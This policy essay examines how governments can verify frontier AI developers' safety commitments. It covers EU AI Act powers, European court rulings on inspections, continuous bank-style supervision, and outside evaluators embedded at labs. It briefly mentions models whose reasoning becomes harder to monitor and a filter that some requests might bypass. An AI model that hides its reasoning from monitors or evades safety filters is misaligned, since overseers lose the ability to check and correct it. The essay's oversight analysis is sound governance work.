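*Bonta* suggests testing whether collection is targeted by counting how often investigators use what they collect. The danger from AI is a stronger reason to demand records than the risk of charity fraud, but California lost because its demand fit its aim poorly, and a greater danger doesn't make an unused file more useful. Legislators could require an AI regulator to report each year which kinds of records had helped it find or rule out a breach, and to stop collecting the others. They would need to make some exception for records that matter only in a rare emergency, such as the list of people who can stop a training run.

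Pressure is the hardest of the three to control through the courts. A developer could rely on *Vullo* if an official threatened it because of its public statements. The ruling would help less if the official wanted something unrelated to speech, such as the early access to models that Anthropic offered during the export controls. The developer would also have to sue the agency that supervises it. Congress could reduce the opportunity for pressure by barring officials who see a developer's confidential records from decisions about its federal contracts and export licences, with an exception for evidence of a serious danger.

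## European powers and the proportionality test

Since 2 August 2026, officials in the European Union have had binding powers to check on frontier developers. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies to any company that provides general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever it is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on these models through its AI Office. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of these models must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

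Before August, the Commission depended on companies to offer access. In May 2026, OpenAI offered to let it use GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission still had no access to Claude Mythos after four or five meetings with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### From a request to a fine

The Commission usually starts by requesting documents. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation that the Act requires, or any other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). It doesn't have to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

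The AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets officials request access through an application programming interface (API), the usual way customers' software reaches a model, or through other technical means, "including source code". Source code here means the human-readable programs that train and run the model.

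The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), issued in July, allows access to include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. Each decision must specify the components and the time limit, and the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off any logs of what the evaluators do. This protects the evaluators' secret test questions, but it also removes a record the developer could use to show that an official had looked at unrelated material. The Commission could keep its own log and release it after the evaluation, though the July rules don't require this.

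Independent experts can carry out the evaluation on the Commission's behalf. When appointing them, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in the past 12 months. The Commission only has to take these contracts into account, but a strict reading of the rule would exclude some of the most skilled evaluators, because many learned to test frontier models by working with developers. Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the provider can object to an expert it considers unqualified or not independent.

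Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding. In urgent cases, the July rules also let the Commission block a model before opening formal proceedings if it finds initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

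Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaches the rules, refuses information or access, gives misleading answers, or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, which is the penalty in our earlier inspection example and 1,200 times the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53.

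Article 94 gives providers procedural rights taken from EU product law, including the right to reasons for a decision and a chance to respond. Before a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally read unredacted documents in the case file, except officials' internal papers, but can't show them to the provider. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it.

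### Entry to a developer's premises

Articles 91 to 94 don't let officials enter a developer's premises, and the EU didn't amend those articles in 2026. The amending regulation, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, did create an inspection power in a new Article 75a(4), but it covers AI systems (products built on models, such as chatbots), not the models themselves. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and border control. It also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

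Officials conducting an inspection may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms. ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built on its own models, so officials could enter an OpenAI office in the EU to check whether the company meets the duties that apply to ChatGPT. They couldn't use this power to check whether OpenAI had assessed a model's systemic risks, because that duty falls under separate rules for models. They also couldn't use it to enter OpenAI's or Anthropic's headquarters in California.

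The same files may concern both a chatbot and its model. Article 75a(8) lets officials use information from an inspection "only for the purpose of this Regulation". That covers the whole AI Act, so it doesn't clearly prevent them from using what they learn about the model. It does stop them from passing the information to an agency that has an unrelated dispute with the company, a limit mostly missing from American inspection rules.

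If national law requires a judge's permission for the inspection, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge checks that any use of force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's own courts can rule on whether the decision to inspect was lawful.

### What the Code of Practice lets officials check

The AI Office can ask more precise questions if it already knows what a company has promised. The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers show that they comply with the Act. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

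The Code's chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk. Signatories write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each new model, they also send the office a report explaining which tests they ran and why they consider the risk acceptable. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The AI Office can therefore check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework and whether outside evaluators took part.

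The company writes all these documents, and signing the Code doesn't give officials any new right to inspect the evidence behind them. But officials can use the documents to make narrow requests under Article 91. For example, an official who has read the model report can ask for the log of one test on one date, instead of everything the company holds on safety.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the companies, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed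 that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks, according to Mondaq. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives more than 30 as the total for both subjects combined, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

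The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, the amended Act lets a company decline a simple request, although it can still be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91 contains no such option for models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Despite the title, a model provider would therefore be unwise to treat its reply as voluntary.

The date of a model's release also affects what the Commission can demand. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. A company could therefore have to provide full documentation for a new model but not yet for the one it replaced.

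By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on their recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

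These are good questions, but the Commission is still relying on the companies' answers. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made the same complaint. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, and to move on to evaluations and fines where necessary. Article 92 already gives the Commission the power to conduct evaluations, but none has been reported.

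### Lessons from competition inspections

No court has yet ruled on the AI Office's powers, but European judges have ruled for decades on how far the Commission may go in investigating cartels and other breaches of competition law. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared a draft of the new inspection powers to those in competition law, and the final text uses some of the same phrases as the judgments.

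In *Hoechst* (1989), a chemical company had turned away European Commission inspectors who were looking for evidence of a plastics cartel. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that business premises didn't have the same protection as a home, but that EU law still protects companies against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention. The Commission had to state what it was looking for, and needed the help of national authorities to overcome resistance.

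The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, gave companies more protection in *Colas Est* (2002). French officials had entered road builders' offices and taken documents without a judge's permission. The court held that the right to respect for the home can cover a company's offices. It found that France had violated this right by letting officials use such wide powers without a court's prior approval.

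Six months later, the Court of Justice took account of that ruling in *Roquette Frères*. It held that a national judge may ask the Commission to explain in detail why it suspects a company, but can't demand to see the evidence itself. Article 75a(4) gives national judges much the same role.

*Deutsche Bahn* (2015) limits what inspectors may look for. The Court rejected the German railway company's argument that the Commission always needs a judge's approval first, because courts can review an inspection afterwards. But it annulled the decisions ordering the second and third of three inspections. Before the first, the Commission had told its staff about a separate complaint that the inspection decision didn't cover. They found documents about it, and the Commission used them to justify the next two inspections. Inspectors may open a new case if they find evidence outside the inspection decision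 by chance, but they may not go in looking for it. If the AI Office told its staff to look for records of a model's training while they were on a developer's premises to check a chatbot, the developer could rely on this ruling.

The French supermarket group Intermarché won its case in 2023 because the Commission hadn't properly recorded the interviews with suppliers on which it based its suspicions. The recording duty came from competition law, so it doesn't automatically apply to AI. Even so, if the AI Office acts on a tip from a developer's employee, it would be wise to record the conversation before the inspection.

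If courts extend these cases to the AI Act, the AI Office will need reasonable grounds for suspicion before it can enter a provider's offices without consent. That would rule out unannounced random visits, which in theory work well as a deterrent. The AI Office could still send Article 91 requests to a random selection of providers and visit only those whose answers looked wrong.

The *Orkem* ruling (1989) limits what the Commission can make a company reveal. A company must answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if they help to prove a breach, but the Commission can't force it to admit one. The AI Office could therefore ask OpenAI when it learned of an intrusion, but probably couldn't require it to explain why reporting the intrusion late broke the law.

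In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court held that confidentiality protects a company's communications with independent outside lawyers, but not with lawyers it employs. Under an earlier ruling, the outside lawyers must also be qualified in Europe. An American developer could therefore have to hand over advice from its own legal department, or from a law firm in San Francisco. Companies that know this may put fewer of their doubts about a release in writing, leaving a verifier with less evidence.

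### Meta's search terms and the data room

In 2020, the Commission was investigating Facebook's use of data and its classified ads service, Marketplace. It ordered Meta to produce every document handled by three managers that contained certain phrases, and threatened a fine of €8 million a day. The phrases included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023). Meta said it had to apply thousands of search terms and produce nearly a million records, PYMNTS reports. The company complained that the demands covered children's school reports and autopsy reports on family members, according to CNA's *Setback for Meta as court adviser backs EU regulators in data spat*.

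Meta asked the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, for urgent protection. The Commission then changed its demands to add a virtual data room for documents with sensitive personal information, as SCL's *Advocate General proposes appeal in abuse of dominance case should be dismissed* (2026) explains. Meta placed these documents in a separate electronic store, where a limited number of investigators could read them with an equal number of Meta's lawyers present. The lawyers could object before a document went into the case file, and a Commission director would settle any remaining dispute.

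The data room controlled which documents investigators could keep and use, but they still had to read a school report to decide that it was irrelevant. The data room therefore limited the later use of documents much more than it limited which documents investigators could see.

The General Court dismissed Meta's challenge in May 2023. Meta had argued that such common words would catch many irrelevant documents, so the demand went beyond what was necessary. According to PwC's *General Court to dismiss action by Meta Platforms*, the court found that Meta had not shown this, or that the data room gave sensitive data too little protection.

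Meta appealed to the Court of Justice. In February 2026 Athanasios Rantos, one of the Court's advisers, proposed dismissing the appeals. He thought that the documents Meta cited weren't sensitive and that strict limits applied to the Commission's access. His opinion, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) summarises, also accepts that the Commission needn't use the data room when it requests documents that mix personal data with other information. The opinion isn't binding, and no judgment has been reported since. The Commission fined Meta €797.7 million in the Marketplace case in 2024, so even if Meta won, the judgment would come long after investigators had read the documents.

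In June 2026 the General Court upheld an even more personal demand, in a merger case involving the media companies Vivendi and Lagardère. Mondaq's *Vivendi/Lagardère* reports that the demand covered messages sent by 15 people, including journalists, over more than three and a half years. It included their private phones if they had used them for work even once. If a message contained a keyword, the companies had to produce the whole conversation.

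The AI Office could try to use Article 91 in the same way to search safety researchers' messages, but it would rarely need such a broad search. After an incident, for example, it could request only messages from the relevant weeks that contain the incident's internal name.

### Testing a demand for source code

Proportionality is the general rule behind many of these decisions. An official measure must be suitable for a legitimate aim, necessary to achieve it, and not excessive in its effects. Suppose a developer says that a filter screens every request to its model, including those from its own staff, for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. To verify this, the AI Office demands all the model's source code.

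The aim is clearly legitimate, because the Act requires the developer to reduce systemic risks. The code that routes requests through the filter could show whether some requests avoid it, so a demand for that code is suitable. The training code would not show how requests are routed, so that part of the demand fails the first step of the test, suitability.

The AI Office must then consider whether a less intrusive check would work as well. If it only wanted to know how often the filter stops customers' attacks, it could send test requests through an API without inspecting any code. But an ordinary customer account can't show how the system treats requests from staff. The July rules also allow employee-level access, so evaluators could repeat the test from several staff accounts. If a dangerous request got through unchecked, they would have disproved the claim without reading the code.

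Even if the filter caught every test request, the evaluators would know only about the accounts they had tried. To check that it covers every account, they would need the routing code, its current settings, and a way to confirm that the developer was running that version. A demand limited to these would probably meet the necessity requirement of the proportionality test.

A developer might object that the AI Office should always have to try an interface first. Article 74(13) of the Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Officials can see their source code only if tests and documents have proved insufficient. Article 92 has no such condition, and the Commission could argue that legislators left it out because the most capable models pose greater dangers. The developer could answer that Article 78 still limits officials to strictly necessary data. I expect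 a court to ask whether testing through the interface could have answered the question, since a cheaper or less intrusive test that leaves the main point open isn't an adequate substitute.

The last step is to weigh the benefit of the demand against the harm it causes. A competitor would learn little from the routing code about how to build a better model, but a criminal could use it to get around the filter. The AI Office could reduce this risk by sending two named experts to read the code on the developer's computers, without taking a copy. With those limits, the demand should pass the test. A demand to copy the whole codebase would fail, because it would put far more at risk without helping the Office learn more about the filter.

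The developer would have to make these arguments in some detail. Meta lost partly because it didn't prove that the Commission's search terms were too broad. A developer would do better to identify the files unrelated to the filter and propose a narrower check that would work equally well.

American law would protect the same developer more in some respects and less in others. An American regulator could subpoena relevant code without showing that a less intrusive method would fail, so the European necessity test gives the developer a stronger objection. An American regulator could also get a warrant to inspect a randomly chosen company, while European case law suggests that the AI Office would need grounds to suspect the company. But American companies can generally get a neutral review before they face a penalty for refusing a demand, whereas a challenge in the EU courts doesn't suspend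 a demand unless a judge orders it. American law also protects confidential advice from a company's own lawyers.

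## Continuous supervision by public officials

Most of the powers that European and American officials hold over AI developers let them obtain one set of documents, run one evaluation or make one visit. Officials watch banks and nuclear power plants much more steadily. Their supervisors have a standing right to information and wide discretion over how to act on it. They talk to staff regularly, and many oversee a single company for years.

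### How officials supervise banks and power plants

In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had a team of 15 to 20 people supervising each of the eight largest bank groups. Supervisors spend most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that large banks send them. They can also demand almost any internal document, sit in on meetings and question employees. Finance workers are not allowed to discuss business on personal email or messaging accounts, because supervisors couldn't check them, but they can still talk privately in person.

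*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) explains that American supervisors used to judge a bank mainly by examining its loans once a year. In the 1990s they also began to look ahead by assessing how the bank manages its risks, though managing them is still the bank's job. Supervisors go into the raw data when a question is especially important or when they suspect that the bank's own summary is misleading. A supervisor of AI developers could likewise start with how a developer decides that a model is safe, and repeat a test only if its result looked odd.

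When bank supervisors find a fault, they usually send a confidential warning called a "matter requiring attention", with a timetable. The bank writes a plan to fix the problem, and the supervisors approve it and track progress. If the bank fails to act, supervisors can issue a public order, fine it, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers. They also rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, and their actions generally become more severe as the rating worsens, according to the congressional watchdog GAO. This is close to the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite described.

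The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its resident inspectors offices at power plants, which makes sense because so much of the danger there lies in physical equipment. Bank supervisors disagree about whether they need to work on site. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, permanently stations staff at large banks, while British regulators mostly don't.

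For the purposes of supervision, AI developers resemble banks more than power plants, because nearly all the evidence is electronic. A supervisor could read reports and interview staff from a government office, and visit the developer's premises for work too sensitive to do elsewhere, such as inspecting a model's weights. Stationing supervisors there permanently would let them meet staff by chance and get a feel for the company's culture, but it would also add the most to the intrusion and to the legal difficulties that resident inspectors face in the United States.

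Supervisors need to see only some of a developer's information. They could start with the evidence that the developer's own safety team relies on, such as reasoning traces, logs with customers' identities removed, and versions of the model without safeguards. They would need training data only for a particular reason, such as a suspicion that someone had planted harmful material in it. They usually wouldn't need to see training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets and rarely show whether it kept a promise. But if a developer argues that a model is safe because of how it was trained, the developer would have to disclose enough of the algorithm to support that claim.

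### Wills's case for supervising AI developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that supervision suits industries in which regulators are uncertain and need to learn. Detailed rules for AI could be out of date soon after a legislature passes them, and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Supervision lets a government build expertise and watch for early warnings without yet imposing rigid rules, and tighten oversight quickly if a serious risk appears.

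Under his proposal, a law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could request more information, interview employees at any level and observe internal meetings. They would therefore learn about new capabilities and models in internal use before the public did.

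At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. Wills wants someone who represents the public to take part in any decision to release a dangerous model, so that the decision does not rest only on the company's judgement or safety commitment.

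These are large powers to give officials, and the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets a demanding condition for them. Governments should use supervision only where it is necessary, which means that:

- no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim
- the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion
- supervision could actually achieve it

The article concludes that frontier AI meets this condition, which is more convincing for some commitments than for others. A regulator can request the few records that show whether a developer tested a model before release without keeping a standing team, so the first part of the condition isn't met in that case. The argument is much stronger for commitments about internal use, because the model, its permissions and its safeguards can all change between two inspections, and an outsider may not know which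 record to request. It is also stronger for commitments that require judgement, such as keeping risk "acceptable". A government applying this condition might therefore continuously supervise a developer's internal use of its models and rely on narrower checks for most other commitments.

### A year at Unicorn AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* describes a year under such a system at a fictional company called Unicorn AI. The law covers the company once its computing power and spending pass fixed thresholds, so no official has to decide whether to include it. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners then works on site.

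| Step | What officials see |
|---|---|
| Unicorn files its safety framework within 60 days | Its tests, danger thresholds and planned safeguards |
| Examiners meet the safety team regularly | Internal test results, reports from staff who attack the model to find its weaknesses, and records of who raised which concern with whom |
| Unicorn makes a confidential filing every quarter | The share of computing power it spends on automated research, and how much of the output humans review |
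| Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally, and a separate federal team tests it for up to 30 days | The model without its safeguards, in a testing environment that the government controls |
| The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to reply | Unicorn's plan to fix the problem and the results of its repeated tests |

Examiners don't approve Unicorn's research or attend its product decisions. The testers are specialists who assess the same danger at every developer, using questions that Unicorn has never seen. If they find nothing within 30 days, Unicorn can start using the model. The testers can get more time only by giving their reasons in writing.

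In the story, the testers get further with cyberattacks than Unicorn's own staff did, which puts the model above a threshold that Unicorn had judged it to be just below. Unicorn thinks its existing safeguards are enough, and the testers disagree. After the findings letter, Unicorn agrees to test more thoroughly and add safeguards, and it keeps the model out of internal use in the meantime because its own framework requires this. The dispute lasts a few weeks and never becomes public. The regulator later makes the more thorough testing method a minimum standard for every developer.

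Unicorn cooperates, so the story ends before any real escalation. If it had refused, a supervisor following the practice in banking would have moved from the private letter to a public order, and then to a fine or restrictions on the business. Officials would probably have wanted more at each stage, such as the original test transcripts or private interviews with the staff who disagreed. Americans for Responsible Innovation would also give the regulator an emergency power for imminent and severe harm, which it expects officials to use rarely.

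The group campaigns for a law like this, and a story can't show that one would work. But the story does describe a change that only continuous supervision is likely to catch. The lead examiner notices that an evaluation that used to take six weeks now takes two, and asks why. An inspector who saw only the latest test record would find that the company had run the test before release, as promised, and might not suspect that anything had changed.

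The examiners compare Unicorn's quarterly filing with their own estimates of how much research the company has automated, and a large difference would be a warning sign. But if they take their figures from the same internal dashboards as the company, both could be wrong in the same way, and the comparison would not reveal the error. The examiners would need to base at least part of their estimate on another source, such as a sample of jobs from the computing logs.

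### What happens when banks get more attention

Supervisors spend the most time on large and troubled banks, so a simple comparison could make supervision appear to cause the trouble. In the version of their study published in 2020, Hirtle and colleagues avoid this problem by using the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, whose borders have hardly changed since 1913. Each district's staff concentrate on its largest banks, so a medium-sized bank gets more attention in a district of small banks than it would in a district of very large ones.

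Supervisors' time records for 2006 to 2014 show that the top banks in a district, usually about five, received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and risk would predict. Hirtle and colleagues then matched each top bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, and compared them from 1991 to 2014. In the 2019 draft, the top banks had about 25% fewer problem loans as a share of their lending, and their earnings varied about 40% less. The gap was widest in downturns. The top banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly.

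Unlike Cal/OSHA's inspections, this extra attention wasn't random. A bank that is large for its district might also face weaker competition, and the researchers concede that they can't fully rule out this explanation. The comparison also excludes the very largest banks, which are the most like a frontier developer, because no similar bank ranks low in another district. All three researchers worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which itself supervises banks.

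Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied what happened when supervision nearly disappeared. In 1983 the agency that oversaw savings and loan associations, a type of mortgage lender, moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas because Dallas had better transport links, not because of the state of the lenders. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving, and only two of the rest were field supervisors. Those two were responsible for almost 500 lenders across five states. Normal supervision didn't return for about two years.

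The same federal rules applied to lenders in other regions, so the researchers could separate the effect of supervision from that of the rules. Their 2018 draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, estimates that by the end of 1985 the affected lenders had increased risky property loans as a share of their assets by over seven percentage points more than lenders elsewhere. The affected lenders also grew 15–21% faster and used accounting tricks to look better capitalised. The build-up of risky loans stopped in 1986, when 250 staff from other regions arrived for six weeks of intensive inspections.

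Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they compared lenders in Arkansas and Missouri, which produced little oil, so the fall in oil prices that hurt Texas in the same period does not seem to explain the result. They also found no such change among similar commercial banks in the region, which had a different supervisor. By a rough calculation, the loss of supervision caused 24 extra failures and cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion.

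This is the best evidence that supervision restrains companies as well as informing officials, but it comes from an industry where supervisors could identify and count risky loans. AI supervisors have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, so the same number of hours might achieve less. Neither study tests whether supervisors have to be on the premises, and neither can separate the effect of their discretion from the effect of having enough staff. The studies support ample staffing more clearly than they support placing supervisors inside the company.

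### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors had already found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it collapsed in March 2023. The bank had 31 open warnings about its safety and soundness, three times the average for similar banks, according to Banking Exchange's *Fed Lists Supervisory Failings in SVB Collapse*. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervisors didn't lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022, and that their approach hadn't kept up as the bank grew larger and more complex (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

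In its own review that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) put the blame first on the bank's managers, who had failed to control basic risks, and on its board, which had failed to hold them to account. It also found that supervisors hadn't fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and hadn't acted forcefully enough on the weaknesses they did find. It partly blamed a policy change that had encouraged supervisors to be less assertive.

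Written testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) gives a different diagnosis. It argues that supervisors had drifted from checking whether banks were financially sound towards something more like management consulting, and that they needed to direct their already considerable powers at the right risks, not simply be tougher. The two accounts are compatible, because a supervisor who sends a bank dozens of warnings of very different importance makes it harder for anyone, including the supervisor, to see which problem could destroy the bank.

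Supervisors of AI developers would need more than access and deadlines. Bank supervisors' warnings normally come with a timetable, yet Silicon Valley Bank still had 31 warnings outstanding. A law could require supervisors to rank their findings and automatically escalate the most serious ones. For instance, a developer that missed the deadline on a critical finding would have to stop using the model internally unless a senior official gave written reasons for an extension. Officials could still be lenient, but they would have to do so openly within the agency and leave a record.

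There is some evidence that formal action works. Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, describes research in which banks took less risk after public enforcement orders. The orders may not explain all of the change, since some of those banks might have become more careful anyway after coming close to trouble.

### Capture and arbitrary decisions

The main objection to supervision is that close and lasting contact with companies makes regulatory capture more likely. Companies can influence supervisors materially, most obviously by hiring them later at much higher pay. The influence can also be cultural, when supervisors spend so long with a company's staff that they come to share the staff's outlook. Wills thinks the danger is especially serious when companies can pay far more than the government, as AI developers can. Supervisors also promise companies confidentiality, so the public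 can't easily tell whether they have been too lenient. In the Unicorn story, nobody outside would know if the lead examiner had let the matter drop.

Financial and nuclear regulators have several ways to keep supervisors from becoming too lenient with the companies they oversee. They can rotate supervisors between companies at least every five years, make them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and have other officials review their work. They can also examine one subject at every company at once, which makes an unusually lenient team easier to notice. The testers in the Unicorn story work this way.

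These defences have costs. A supervisor who leaves after five years takes away the detailed knowledge that justified a dedicated team. Dividing the job between several agencies makes it harder for a company to capture all of them, but it may let the company choose the most lenient one. Hirtle and colleagues cite research showing that banks that switched between state and national supervision typically got a better rating from the new supervisor. Some of those banks may have deserved the better rating, but a developer choosing between a state and a federal supervisor would also be tempted to pick the more lenient one.

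Supervisors can also be too harsh, or treat two companies differently for no good reason. Wills accepts that wide discretion is in tension with the rule of law and that companies may not know how to comply. He replies that discretion also lets supervisors respond mildly to minor problems and gives companies a reason to be candid. That reply depends on trusting officials, and the American government's handling of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 gave developers some reason to distrust them. Neither case involved a supervisor with a clear remit, a deadline or a published standard.

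The Unicorn system limits discretion by holding the company to its own threshold and giving the testers 30 days. But the testers choose how hard to push the model, and in the story that choice determines whether it crosses the threshold. A developer should therefore be able to ask a second team to repeat a disputed test. The model could stay out of use during the second test, provided that the second team also had a deadline.

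### Remit, staff and theft

Wills warns that giving a supervisor a wider remit would burden companies and distract officials from the most serious risks. According to the House testimony, much the same happened in banking. A statute could limit the supervisor to named dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and leave privacy and discrimination to other agencies. That limit would be harder to maintain than to enact, because after a scandal legislators may find it quicker to give a new task to officials already inside the companies than to set up another agency.

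Continuous supervision would require few people, but they would be hard to find. Twelve developers with 10 to 12 examiners each would require 120 to 144 people, about as many as the Federal Reserve had in its dedicated teams for the eight largest banks. The government would also need model testers and would compete with the developers for them. Wills suggests attracting staff with public service and the chance to make important decisions, while Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes special hiring and pay rules. The move to Dallas shows that such a team can be fragile. In the following fiscal year, trainees made up about twice as large a share of examiners in that district as in the system as a whole.

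Supervisors also collect secrets that others want to steal. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had accessed the emails of some executives and employees. The emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that the agency used in its examinations. An AI supervisor would be at least as attractive a target, particularly to foreign intelligence services.

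The usual precaution is to inspect model weights on the developer's premises without taking a copy. This protects the weights but not supervisors' email, which is what the intruders at the OCC were reading. A findings letter that describes a security hole or a way around the developer's safeguards could be nearly as useful to a thief as the weights. Supervisors could keep such details on a system inside the company, send headquarters only the finding and its deadline, and delete what they no longer need. The developer would then hold the evidence against itself, so the agency would need a way to detect changes, such as keeping a digital fingerprint of each file.

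## Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

A government can also rely on a private body to examine the developer's files and models and report only its conclusions, such as "the company tested all but two of the models it released this year". Officials then don't read staff messages or store descriptions of security holes, and the people who do see this material can't fine the company or delay its next release. Investors rely on a similar arrangement when an accounting firm audits a company's books. But a government that sees only the conclusions can't easily tell whether the private body looked hard enough or was free to report what it found.

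### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company's offices. They would get desks, access badges and a view of its training and safety procedures, according to Ough (2026) in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* They could publish their main findings, including what access Anthropic had refused them, without editorial control by the company. Sam Altman backed the plan within hours and promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access".

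Within a week, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, replied with a public letter setting out its conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the Forum wanted the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as a company's internal assessors. It also wanted access to the board, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation, and several evaluators with different specialities at each company. The Forum's members would get much of this work, so they have an interest in the outcome. Even so, access to the board is a sensible demand, because an evaluator may need to report on the managers who control its access.

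The White House Accord of 29 September made independent evaluation one of its four safety measures, but as The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* points out, it didn't specify how to conduct the reviews. A company could therefore commission a narrow review, control what the reviewer published, and still claim to comply. The September pledges were much more demanding than the accord.

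### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend). The METR employees may not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

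Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information, so readers would know that something was missing and whether METR objected.

METR is the only evaluator with terms this generous. NDTV describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier, so it would need Anthropic's approval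 to publish a finding that the chapter was misleading.

Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. A new evaluator might well misread a test result, but letting the company comment and correct errors before publication would deal with that without giving it a veto.

The ban on sharing information about architecture is harder to assess. Anthropic says this information has a high risk of leaking, and a rival could use it. But some AI researchers worry about new architectures that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps, which would make them harder to monitor. METR can test whether a finished model's written reasoning matches its behaviour, but it may not learn that Anthropic is planning a less transparent design until the company has trained the model.

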